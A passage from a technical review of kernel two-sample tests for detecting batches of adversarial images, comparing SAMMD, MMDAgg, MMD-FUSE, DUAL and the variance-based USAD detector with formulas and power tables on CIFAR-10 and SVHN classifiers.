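$$k(x,y)=\bigl[(1-c)\,s(x,y)+c\bigr]\,q(x,y).$$

- *s*(*x*, *y*) is a Gaussian kernel on the features *g*(*x*) and *g*(*y*). It is not characteristic on its own, because two different images with the same features have a similarity of 1.
- *q*(*x*, *y*) is a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels, and it is characteristic. As a multiplier it also limits the total, since *k* can never exceed *q*. If the bandwidth of *q* is much smaller than the usual distance between images, all similarities are close to zero and the features are of no use. If it is very large, *q* is close to 1 and the kernel depends almost entirely on the features.
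- *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps a share of the pure pixel kernel in the mixture.

The squared MMD is linear in the kernel, which shows what *c* does:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_k=(1-c)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{sq}+c\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_q .$$

The last term is positive whenever *P* ≠ *Q*, so the whole kernel is characteristic, but in practice this term contributes little. With *c* = 0.1 and a pixel bandwidth of 18, it is at most 0.0009 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

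An attack can move the features of every image without changing their distribution. For example, if cats and dogs are equally common and an attack gives every cat the features of a dog and every dog the features of a cat, the distribution of features stays the same, although the classifier is now wrong about every image. The error-rate argument for a large total variation distance does not apply to features, because the features alone no longer reveal the true label. The product *sq* could in principle still detect the swap, since images with the pixels of a cat and the features of a dog are new, but the signal might be weak.

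Real attacks seem less tidy. In Gao and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of the features, clean images form groups by class, and this structure breaks down for adversarial images.

### Splitting, fitting and testing

SAMMD leaves the classifier unchanged and fits only three numbers: *c* and the two bandwidths. The procedure is as follows.

1. Split both the reference set and the batch into a fitting part and a test part.
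2. Draw a small random subset from each fitting part and estimate MMD²/*s* with the current kernel.
3. Adjust the three numbers by a gradient step that raises this ratio, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
4. Compute the squared MMD on the two test parts with the fitted kernel.
5. Compare it with resampled values from the wild bootstrap, which allows for dependence between adversarial inputs. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the actual one.

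Batch sizes in this literature may be counted before or after the split. A batch of 500 can therefore mean 250 inputs in the test itself, if counted before, or 1,000 queries in total, if counted after.

### Power against six attacks

Gao and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. They used six attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Square, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with a per-pixel budget, and APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size. Budgets ranged from 6/255 to 20/255, and most comparisons used sets of 500 images. At 8/255, SAMMD had the highest power of all the tests against every attack, and it remained the most powerful at the other budgets.

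A preprint of the study, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), gives exact figures for SVHN at perturbation budgets from 8/255 to 22/255. The table shows the power of each test.

| Test | What it fits | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 20/255 | Carlini-Wagner, 8/255 | APGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | kernel on the classifier's features | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
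| MMD-D | deep kernel with a trained network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| ME | a few points at which to compare mean embeddings | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| C2ST-L | classifier, comparing average scores | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| C2ST-S | classifier, comparing accuracy with chance | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| MMD-O | bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel on pixels | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
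| SCF | a few frequencies at which to compare smoothed Fourier transforms | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| MMD-G | nothing (Gaussian kernel on pixels) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Fitting the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel on pixels brought almost no improvement here at ordinary perturbation budgets and clearly improved detection only at the largest ones. Against APGD, the fitted kernel detected 18% of batches at 18/255, 37% at 20/255 and 64% at 22/255, compared with 8%, 11% and 17% for the unfitted kernel. Against PGD at 22/255, the fitted kernel detected 21% and the unfitted kernel 6%.

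This result is much worse than those reported for FGSM and Square, where fitting the bandwidth raised power a great deal. One possible reason is that FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget and Square changes whole patches at once, so their perturbations may cancel out less across images than PGD's. Fitting the bandwidth therefore improves power in some settings, but a defender can't rely on it.

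Several entries are below 0.05, so these tests flagged adversarial batches less often than a correctly set threshold would flag clean ones. This could happen if the two sets were paired, with one containing the attacked versions of the images in the other.

The result for the mean-embedding (ME) test is more surprising, with a power of about 0.8. This test also uses a Gaussian kernel, but it compares the two mean embeddings at only a few points, whose positions it fits. If it ran on raw pixels, as such tests usually do, then the pixels contain plenty of information about the attack. The ordinary MMD can miss a difference concentrated in a few places because it averages over the whole witness function.

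The deep kernel also did far better than either classifier test at 8/255. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that a test should learn only the features in advance and make the final comparison on the test data.

SAMMD and the trained deep kernel had nearly the same power. Averaged over all budgets, SAMMD reached 0.992 and the deep kernel 0.989 against PGD, and 0.992 and 0.985 against Carlini-Wagner. Their entries of 0.97 are 0.967 to three decimals, with a standard error of 0.033. The mean and standard error add up to 1, as they do when a single run falls short and all the others detect every batch. With 30 runs, that single run would have detected nothing. The typical problem with a fitted kernel may therefore be an occasional fit that fails completely, which an average of 0.97 does not show.

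### Is it the features or the fitting?

SAMMD differs from the earlier Gaussian tests in its features, its fitted parameters and its bootstrap. To isolate the effect of the features, Gao and colleagues also tested the fitted Gaussian kernel and the trained deep kernel with the same wild bootstrap as SAMMD. SAMMD still had the highest power of the three.

The comparison with the fitted Gaussian kernel is more informative because both tests fit only a few parameters by the same criterion, so the gain must come from the features. The gain also appears on SVHN, where power against PGD at 8/255 rises from 0.02 with the Gaussian kernel to 0.97 with the features.

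SAMMD's advantage over the trained deep kernel is less clear. SAMMD did better in this ablation but not on SVHN, where both tests were near maximum power. Training a network from scratch on the batch takes more data than fitting three parameters, so SAMMD is most likely to have an advantage when there are few images. Zhou and colleagues have since also used the classifier's features, but they report that the MMD on those features still loses power in small batches, even with a carefully tuned kernel.

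The ablation omits the opposite case, in which the test uses the classifier's features without any fitting. The benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues includes a similar comparison. MMD on the features of an untrained network detected only about half as many FGSM cases as one-dimensional tests on the classifier's output probabilities. Only the second method used a network trained to distinguish the classes, but it also used a different kind of test, so the features alone do not explain the gap.

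### How far an attack moves the features

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026), Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne report measurements made without any fitting. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images each. Three had no defence, and 45 had adversarial training, meaning they also learned from attacked images. They then compared the second-to-last-layer features of 1,000 test images before and after an attack, using a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic.

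The table gives their results for FGSM, averaged over three networks of each kind. The defended networks had been trained on FGSM images at the same budget.

| Budget | Accuracy, undefended | Squared MMD, undefended | Accuracy, FGSM-trained | Squared MMD, FGSM-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.86 | 0.0002 | 0.87 | 0.0001 |
| 4/255 | 0.81 | 0.0007 | 0.85 | 0.0004 |
| 8/255 | 0.66 | 0.0026 | 0.80 | 0.0011 |
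| 16/255 | 0.30 | 0.0096 | 0.72 | 0.0032 |
| 32/255 | 0.04 | 0.0341 | 0.53 | 0.0091 |

Each doubling of the budget multiplied the squared MMD of the undefended networks by between 3.5 and 4. This is close to the theoretical factor of 4, since the squared MMD is predicted to grow with the square of the budget.

The measurements also show how much the perturbations cancel out. At 4/255, the attack moved the features of the undefended networks by 2.26 on average, while two clean images were typically 31 apart. The bandwidth was about 22, so the upper bound on the squared MMD is (2.26/22)², or about 0.011. The measured value was 0.0007, about 6% of the bound. The low similarity between typical images accounts for a factor of about 0.37 in this reduction. The remaining factor of about 0.17 comes mostly from perturbations that push the average feature vector in different directions.

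The features moved by 7% of the typical distance. The mean change in pixels was 0.33, or about 3% of the typical distance if MNIST images are usually 10 apart. These small networks therefore only roughly doubled the relative size of the perturbation. The deeper classifiers that Gao and colleagues used may amplify attacks much more.

These values give rough batch sizes if the features form ten tight clusters, one per class, with a similarity of 0.37 between clusters. The clean-batch noise then has nine components of 0.063 each, and the constant *r* in the power formula is about 1. Power reaches one half when each of the two samples has *r*/MMD² images, which is about 1,500 at 4/255, 400 at 8/255 and 100 at 16/255. Unfitted features can thus detect an attack that ruins a classifier, but detecting a mild one takes a large batch.

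Ismalej and colleagues also ran permutation tests, but the p-values don't reliably show whether an attack can be detected, because both samples contained the same 1,000 images. For the networks trained against L2 attacks, FGSM with a perturbation size of 2/255 gave p-values of 1.000. If the samples were independent and had no detectable difference, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The matched pairs caused this discrepancy, and may also have distorted Carlini and Wagner's test.

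Adversarial training reduced the squared MMD by a factor of three at 16/255. Making the classifier more robust therefore weakens the signal a test can extract from its features, although the attacks also do less damage.

Accuracy and movement of the features can rank defences in opposite orders, as they did when each network was scored against the attack it had trained on. The attack that made one group of networks look most robust was weak. At a nominal 8/255, it changed the pixels by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.67 for FGSM. When every network faced FGSM at 32/255, the two measures gave the same ranking, with accuracy falling as squared MMD rose.

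### Which layer to use, and whose classifier

Gao and colleagues compared five layers of ResNet-18 by the MMD between their outputs for clean and adversarial images. Among the four convolutional layers, the last had the largest MMD. The network's second-to-last layer, which they chose for SAMMD, had a larger MMD still. It averages the last convolutional layer's outputs over the image and has far fewer dimensions.

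This supports the idea that an attack's effect grows as it passes through the network. But it is indirect evidence for the choice of layer, because a larger MMD doesn't always mean higher power. Power also depends on the noise, which differs between layers, and the MMD depends on the bandwidth used at each layer.

So far the test has used features from the classifier under attack. A defender may face adversarial examples made for another model, so Gao and colleagues also made PGD images at 8/255 with one of the two ResNets and took the test's features from the other. SAMMD still worked well, both with small sets and when they mixed in clean images.

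They attribute this to transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one classifier to fool others. The explanation is plausible, but ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have nearly the same design and were trained on the same images, so transfer to a very different network could be weaker. An image that doesn't fool the defender's classifier may not change that classifier's features much, so the test might miss it, but it is also less of a threat to that defender.

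### The cost of splitting the batch

Clean images are usually plentiful, so splitting the reference set reduces power only slightly, but splitting the batch reduces it a lot. In the running example with a squared MMD of 0.01 and *r* = 2, a test with 200 inputs on each side has a power of 0.50. If half of them are used to fit the kernel, the remaining 100 give a power of only 0.16 with the same kernel. To get back to 0.50, the fitted kernel has to double the squared MMD without adding noise. In very large samples, the ratio MMD²/*s* has to grow only by a factor of √2.

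The SVHN results suggest that the gain from using features instead of pixels easily outweighs this drawback. Tuning the bandwidth of an already reasonable kernel may not improve the test enough to do so.

Small batches also make the fit unreliable. If only 25 inputs are available for fitting, chance differences between two clean samples can produce an estimated squared MMD of up to about 0.08 in the running example, eight times the true signal. The procedure then tends to select a kernel that separates these particular 25 inputs from the reference images but works no better than any other on the test half. The risk of such overfitting grows with the number of parameters, which favours SAMMD, with three parameters, over methods that fit a whole network. The risk is also higher when only part of the batch is adversarial, because the signal in the fitting half shrinks with the square of that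 share.

*Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) addresses this problem by learning from related tasks. If the defender has other pairs of samples that differ in a similar way, they can guide the choice of kernel. The fit then needs very few inputs from the current batch, which leaves nearly all of the batch for the test. The paper also discusses selective inference, which avoids splitting the data by adjusting the test's threshold to account for how the kernel was chosen. That method worked only with restricted families of kernels and a less accurate estimate of the MMD, and in the paper's experiments it had much less power than splitting the data.

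Defenders can easily produce related tasks for adversarial examples by attacking their own classifier. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes the DDAD defence of Zhang and colleagues, which does this in a separate training phase. DDAD fits the kernel to maximise the test's power to distinguish clean from adversarial images, then uses the same kernel for every incoming batch.

If the kernel is fitted in advance, the test can use every input in the batch, and no fitting is needed as queries come in. The permutation threshold stays valid because the kernel doesn't depend on the tested inputs. However, the defender can't adapt the kernel to each batch. A kernel fitted to one kind of attack will detect a new kind only if both change the features in similar ways, whereas SAMMD's procedure fits the kernel to whatever attack is in the batch, if the batch is large enough.

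## Experiments that combine several kernels or measure spread

A defender can run several fixed kernels on the whole batch and combine their results. This avoids having to set aside part of the batch to fit a kernel, or to guess a single kernel's bandwidth beforehand. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) lists such combinations among the ways to adapt a kernel test without splitting the data. In 2026, some researchers who develop these combinations argued that choosing a kernel is only part of the problem, and that a detector should also measure how widely the classifier's features are spread.

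### MMDAgg: many bandwidths with corrected thresholds

The best bandwidth can be far from the typical distance between inputs. BLOB, a common synthetic benchmark, compares two mixtures whose clusters differ only in shape. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* that most of the variance in such data is unrelated to the difference between the mixtures, which lies at a smaller scale. The median heuristic therefore sets the bandwidth too wide, and photographs pose a similar problem.

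The obvious remedy is to run a test at each of several bandwidths and raise an alarm if any of them rejects, but at a level of 0.05 each, these tests would together raise too many false alarms. MMDAgg, which Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, corrects the thresholds:

1. Give each kernel *k* a weight *w*ₖ, with weights that add up to at most 1.
2. Compute the squared MMD with every kernel, on the actual samples and on many reshuffled ones.
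3. For a trial value *u*, set each kernel's threshold so that a fraction *u* *w*ₖ of its shuffled values exceed it.
4. Find the largest *u* for which at most 5% of the shuffles exceed any threshold.
5. Flag the batch if any kernel's actual value exceeds its threshold.

With ten equally weighted kernels, the Bonferroni correction would test each at level 0.005. If the ten statistics always rose and fell together, each kernel could use the full 0.05 without raising the overall false-alarm rate. MMDAgg uses the shuffles to estimate where the kernels lie between these extremes, so it loses less power than Bonferroni when neighbouring bandwidths give similar results. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur note that even the plain Bonferroni correction worsens the minimax rates only by the log log factor.

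Schrab and colleagues found that MMDAgg was clearly more powerful than other MMD tests on synthetic data with smooth densities, and that it came close to tests that use neural networks on image data. Zhou and colleagues report in *DUAL* that the original MMDAgg experiments showed no gain in power from increasing the number of kernels from 10 to 100 or even 1,000.

### MMD-FUSE: a soft maximum

MMDAgg makes a separate decision for each kernel. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, instead combine the kernels into one statistic and run a single permutation test on it. With *c* equally weighted kernels, the statistic is

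$$\mathrm{FUSE}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{1}{c}\sum_{k}\exp\left(\lambda\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_k}{\sqrt{N_k}}\right)\right),$$

where *N*ₖ is the average squared value of kernel *k* over pairs of inputs. Dividing by √*N*ₖ puts the kernels on a common scale. A narrow kernel gives low similarities for almost all pairs, so without this step its squared MMD would be tiny next to that of a wide kernel, even if it separated the samples better. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) uses the same construction with a different measure of distance in place of the MMD.

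The formula is a soft maximum. As λ increases, the result moves from roughly the average of the normalised values to roughly the largest. For values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and λ = 10, the result is 0.30, halfway between the average of 0.2 and the maximum of 0.4. Several kernels that each give moderate evidence can therefore together lead to a rejection, which cannot happen in MMDAgg.

*Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) warns against using the plain maximum, because it grows with every added kernel, relevant or not. In a permutation test, this growth would reduce power, because the threshold rises even when the added kernels don't help detect a difference. It would not cause extra false alarms, since the maximum computed on shuffled data grows too.

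The kernels in MMD-FUSE may depend on the data, as long as they do not depend on which inputs belong to the batch. Bandwidths taken from quantiles of the distances in the pooled data meet this condition, as does a deep kernel trained on that data without the labels "reference" and "batch". The test can then use every input. Biggs and colleagues also prove that large random deviations of the statistic are exponentially unlikely, whether or not the distributions differ.

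### DUAL: kernels that are both powerful and different

Neither MMDAgg nor MMD-FUSE trains its kernels to separate the two samples, and a large set of kernels may contain many that duplicate each other or contribute nothing. In *DUAL*, Zhou and colleagues combined 20 kernels on BLOB and found that some random subsets of five had more power than the full set.

They also tried adding a second kernel to a good first one. The strongest candidate helped less than a slightly weaker one, because its statistic was more closely correlated with the first kernel's. The candidate that differed most from the first kernel helped least, because it had little power of its own.

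DUAL takes correlation into account by collecting the squared MMD estimates of all the kernels in a vector *U* and computing

$$T=n^2\,U^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,U ,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of *nU* for clean data. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) had used a similar statistic with fixed kernels. Suppose two kernels both give values two standard deviations above zero. If they are uncorrelated, *T* is 8. If their correlation is 0.9, *T* is 4.2, hardly more than the 4 that one of them would give alone. The formula also puts a lot of weight on unusual disagreement. If one of the two correlated kernels gives 2 and the other 0, *T* is 21.

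The full procedure splits the data, so DUAL gives up one of the advantages of the other two methods:

1. On the training half, adjust the kernels by gradient steps to maximise *T*.
2. Transform the vector *U* so that its components are uncorrelated for clean data, and record the sign of each component.
3. On the test half, compute the same components and keep only those whose sign matches the one from training.
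4. Add up the squares of the remaining components and compare the sum with a wild-bootstrap threshold, applying the same selection in every bootstrap round.

For clean data, a component's sign matches by chance about half the time, so the selection roughly halves the threshold. When the distributions differ, the signs of the informative components match more reliably as the samples grow, so the selection lowers the statistic only slightly. On BLOB, removing either the selection or the correction for correlation reduced power.

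The table shows the power of the three methods on BLOB when each started with ten kernels and bandwidths taken from the data.

| Sample size *N* | DUAL | MMDAgg | MMD-FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In their main benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues trained DUAL on *N* inputs and tested it on another *N*, but tested the other methods on all 2*N*. DUAL's advantage on BLOB is largest at intermediate sample sizes and disappears at 50, where the training half is probably too small to improve the kernels. With random starting bandwidths, power at *N* = 300 fell to 0.83 for DUAL, 0.73 for MMDAgg and 0.74 for MMD-FUSE.

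DUAL also had the highest power to distinguish real MNIST digits from generated ones, and ImageNet photographs from a newer collection of the same kind. None of these benchmarks contains adversarial examples. With 900 ImageNet images, training took 22 seconds per test, compared with 1.5 seconds for the test itself.

### The argument that the statistic is the problem

In *USAD* (June 2026), Zhou and colleagues argue that better kernels cannot fully solve the problem of detecting adversarial examples in small batches, because MMD responds too weakly to changes in the spread of the features. At a classifier's second-to-last layer, they measured clearly higher variance in adversarial batches than in clean ones, but the MMD values of the two groups largely overlapped.

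They therefore propose a statistic called variance discrepancy (VD). The variance of a distribution *P* in the kernel's feature space is

$$V_P=\mathrm{E}[k(X,X)]-\mathrm{E}[k(X,X')],$$

where *X* and *X′* are independent draws from *P*. The variance is low when inputs resemble each other and high when they do not. VD is the squared difference (*V_P* − *V_Q*)². With a Gaussian kernel *k*(*X*, *X*) is always 1, so this simplifies to

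$$\mathrm{VD}=\bigl(\mathrm{E}[k(Y,Y')]-\mathrm{E}[k(X,X')]\bigr)^2 .$$

These are two of the three averages in the squared MMD. VD leaves out the third, the similarity between the reference set and the batch, so it measures only whether the inputs in the batch resemble each other as much as clean inputs do.

### Does MMD miss changes of spread?

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it cannot. E[*k*(*X*, *X′*)] is the squared length of the mean embedding μ_P, so VD compares the lengths of the two mean embeddings, while MMD is the distance between them. Two vectors of different lengths cannot be the same vector. More precisely, because neither embedding is longer than 1,

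$$\bigl|\lVert\mu_Q\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2\bigr|=\bigl|\lVert\mu_Q\rVert-\lVert\mu_P\rVert\bigr|\,\bigl(\lVert\mu_Q\rVert+\lVert\mu_P\rVert\bigr)\le 2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q),$$

so VD is never more than four times the squared MMD. Zhou and colleagues write that adversarial features can become more or less dispersed "without necessarily shifting the mean embedding". That is possible with a linear kernel, whose MMD compares only ordinary means, but not with the Gaussian kernel they use for VD.

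Their claim makes more sense for small samples. The difference in squared length equals the inner product ⟨μ_Q − μ_P, μ_Q + μ_P⟩, so VD measures the gap between the distributions in a single direction. MMD adds up the gap in all directions, along with the random error in each. If the attack mostly changes the embedding's length, VD keeps nearly all the signal and avoids most of the noise.

The example below uses 64 independent standard normal features, a bandwidth of 11.3 (the typical distance between two inputs) and 50 inputs on each side. The powers are normal approximations.

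| Change in the batch | Squared MMD | Power of MMD | VD | Power of VD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of every feature 10% higher | 0.0016 | about 0.2 | 0.0036 | above 0.99 |
| Mean shifted by a distance of 2 | 0.019 | above 0.99 | 0 | about 0.05 |

In the first row, the squared MMD is smaller than the standard deviation of its estimate on clean data (0.0022). An MMD test would need about 120 inputs on each side to reach a power of one half. In the second row, VD is exactly zero because moving a distribution without changing its shape leaves all the distances within it unchanged, so no amount of data would help VD detect the shift.

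Mixed batches create another blind spot. If a share η of the batch is adversarial, with distribution *A*, then Zhou and colleagues' formula for the variance of the mixture gives

$$V_Q-V_P=\eta\,\bigl[(V_A-V_P)+(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A)\bigr].$$

The squared MMD appears here because mixing two groups with different averages adds spread. If the adversarial features are more tightly clustered than the clean ones, the two terms have opposite signs and can cancel. For example, if *V_A* is 0.01 lower than *V_P* and the squared MMD is 0.02, a half-adversarial batch has exactly the same variance as a clean one.

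### How the claim fares on real attacks

The best evidence for Zhou and colleagues' diagnosis comes from varying the bandwidth. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 2/255 and tested 50 adversarial images against 100 clean ones, using bandwidths from a quarter to four times the median heuristic's value. SAMMD's power stayed between 0.28 and 0.32, while VD's was about 0.78 throughout. Tuning the bandwidth of SAMMD, an MMD test, therefore closed little of the gap. SAMMD did best at the narrowest bandwidth, so a still narrower one might have helped a little. VD's power varied by only 0.002, which is surprising because a kernel at a quarter of the median gives most pairs of images a similarity near zero.

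The same study shows that the kernel matters as well. With only 10 adversarial images at 4/255, SAMMD detected 29% of batches, DUAL 75% and VD all of them. Like SAMMD, DUAL is an MMD test, so better kernels closed about two thirds of the gap between SAMMD and VD. DUAL combined only two kernels in this comparison because Zhou and colleagues limited all the multi-kernel tests to match the two statistics in their own method.

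VD does worse than MMD on some networks. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, SAMMD detected every batch of 50 FGSM images at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and above. VD's power peaked at 0.81 at 3/255 and fell to 0.64 at 8/255. Evidently, the larger perturbation moved the features further without making their overall spread more unusual. On a wide residual network attacked with PGD at 4/255, VD had a power of 0.32 and SAMMD 0.37.

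### Covariance under random noise

To cover cases that VD misses, Zhou and colleagues add a statistic based on how each image reacts to noise. Attacks often push an image only just across a decision boundary, where a classifier's features may be less stable. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures this as follows:

1. Make 200 copies of each image and add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to every pixel.
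2. Compute the classifier's features for every copy, after reducing their number with principal component analysis.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the 200 feature vectors, which records how strongly the features vary and which of them vary together.
4. Compute the squared MMD between the covariance matrices of the reference images and those of the batch, using a kernel that compares matrices.

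PCD is therefore an MMD test on a different kind of feature. Its success supports the view that existing detectors compare the wrong properties of images, but it is not evidence against using MMD to compare those properties.

In a two-dimensional simulation, Zhou and colleagues separately varied the spread of the inputs and their distance from the decision boundary. When they increased the spread, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.22 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the inputs closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.5 to 0.02, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD hardly changed. The simulation confirms that the two statistics respond to different changes. It does not show that MMD would have missed either change, because Zhou and colleagues did not compute MMD on the same data.

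PCD requires a lot of computation, with 10,000 additional runs of the classifier for a batch of 50 images. In a test with 10 adversarial images, reducing the number of noisy copies from 200 to 100 left the power at 0.50 and cut the running time from 0.64 to 0.37 seconds. With 50 copies, power fell to 0.35.

### USAD and its ablations

Uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD) combines VD and PCD with DUAL's quadratic formula. It estimates the covariance matrix of the two statistics in advance by repeatedly drawing pairs of clean samples, and keeps this matrix fixed while a permutation test sets the threshold. MMDAgg should also be able to combine VD and PCD, because it compares each statistic only with its own shuffled values. Zhou and colleagues disagree, saying that MMDAgg needs comparable thresholds and so could not combine such different statistics.

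The next table gives the results of two ablations on CIFAR-10, using 100 reference images and 50 adversarial images made with PGD. The last two columns come from a separate run.

| Budget | PCD | VD | Equal-weight sum | USAD | USAD, separate run | USAD with MMD added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 2/255 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
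| 3/255 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding MMD as a third statistic clearly reduced power at the two smallest budgets. A statistic with little signal still adds noise and raises the threshold. For independent normal statistics, the 5% threshold for a sum of squares rises from 5.99 with two terms to 7.81 with three. The ablation covers only an attack that VD detects well, so it does not show that MMD is useless in general. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that without MMD, USAD has no statistic aimed at a pure shift of the features.

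The benefit of weighting by correlation is less certain. USAD had higher power than the equal-weight sum, by 0.045 at 1/255 and 0.024 at 2/255, but its power at 1/255 differed by almost 0.03 between the two runs. USAD was also barely better than VD alone in this ablation.

PCD contributed much more in the study's main results, which used 50 reference images. At 2/255, USAD reached a power of 0.93 and VD reached 0.69. PCD alone reached 0.92 at 3/255, three times its power in the ablation. The ablation's larger reference set should not have reduced power, so the experiments must have differed in some other way. The strongest evidence for including PCD comes from other networks. It detected every FGSM batch on the vision transformer, and on the wide residual network it raised power against PGD from 0.32 with VD alone to 0.96 with USAD.

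Zhou and colleagues also compared VD with the maximum variance discrepancy (MVD), an earlier statistic that compares the full covariance operators of two distributions in the kernel's feature space. VD compares only the traces of these operators, meaning the total variance over all directions. MVD can therefore detect a change in the shape of the spread that leaves the total unchanged, which VD cannot. With the same images, kernel and permutations, and 50 images on each side, VD nevertheless had more power against all four attacks they tried:

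| Attack | VD | MVD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| PGD | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| AutoAttack | 1.00 | 0.95 |

VD also took a little over half as long to compute as MVD. It probably outperformed MVD for the same reason it outperformed MMD in small batches. A single number is easier to estimate from 50 images than a whole operator, and these attacks happen to change that number.

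## Experiments on batch size and the share of adversarial inputs

A batch test has to wait for inputs to arrive, so a defender wants to know how few are enough and how many harmless ones an attacker can mix in before the test fails. The most detailed measurements come from the experiments on USAD, a detector that combines variance discrepancy (VD) with PCD, a measure of how features change under noise. In the main setup, USAD needed only ten adversarial images to detect an attack, while SAMMD still missed about one in six batches of 50. When a fifth of the batch was adversarial, only VD still detected most batches.

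### Earlier results with sets of 500

In 2021, Gao and colleagues varied the batch size and the share of adversarial images for PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. SAMMD worked across the batch sizes they tried. They then fixed the batch size at 500 and replaced between 0% and 100% of the adversarial images with clean ones, and SAMMD did much better than all the other tests. Both results held when they attacked a ResNet-34 instead of a ResNet-18. They published these results as curves without the underlying numbers, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the tests than for any particular batch size.

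Their set size includes only the images being tested. They fitted the kernel on a separate 500 adversarial and 500 clean images, so a defender following the same procedure on a fully adversarial stream would need about 1,000 queries before the first decision.

### Batches of 10 to 50 adversarial images

Zhou and colleagues tested much smaller batches. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with five steps of PGD at 4/255 and filled each batch entirely with adversarial images. Each figure is the share of 1,000 batches that the test flagged at a significance level of 0.05.

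| Test | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

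Each additional ten images removed about 30% of SAMMD's remaining misses. If that continued, SAMMD would reach a power of 0.95 at a little over 80 images. That estimate is probably optimistic. In a separate run, for which the paper names no attack or budget, an MMD test on the classifier's features had a power of 0.59 at 20 images, 0.78 at 50 and 0.91 at 100.

The batch sizes for SAMMD probably don't count the images used to fit its kernel. Zhou and colleagues ran it with the default settings of Gao and colleagues, which include the separate fitting set of 500 adversarial images. A defender who has seen only ten queries has no such set and would have to fit the kernel in advance on attacks they generated themselves. VD did far better than SAMMD even though it needs no fitting, a difference that would favour SAMMD.

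Ten images are not always enough. On two wider networks, also trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked at 4/255, USAD's detection of some attacks was still imperfect with 50 images.

| Network and attack | SAMMD | MMDAgg | MMD-FUSE | DUAL | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, PGD | 0.367 | 0.682 | 0.748 | 0.882 | 0.959 |
| WideResNet-28, BIM | 0.287 | 0.628 | 0.789 | 0.523 | 0.860 |
| WideResNet-70, PGD | 0.485 | 0.634 | 0.698 | 0.735 | 0.982 |
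| WideResNet-70, BIM | 0.416 | 0.577 | 0.700 | 0.749 | 0.956 |

The ranking of the MMD tests also changes here. DUAL was the best of them in three of the four rows, but it did worse than both MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE against BIM on the WideResNet-28.

### Mixed batches of 50

In the next experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the batch at 50 images and the perturbation budget at 4/255, but replaced part of the batch with clean images.

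| Adversarial share | SAMMD | MMDAgg | MMD-FUSE | DUAL | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.828 | 1.000 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 80% | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.990 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.344 | 0.992 | 0.330 | 0.806 | 0.356 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.196 | 0.548 | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.142 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.052 | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.066 | 0.778 | 0.350 |

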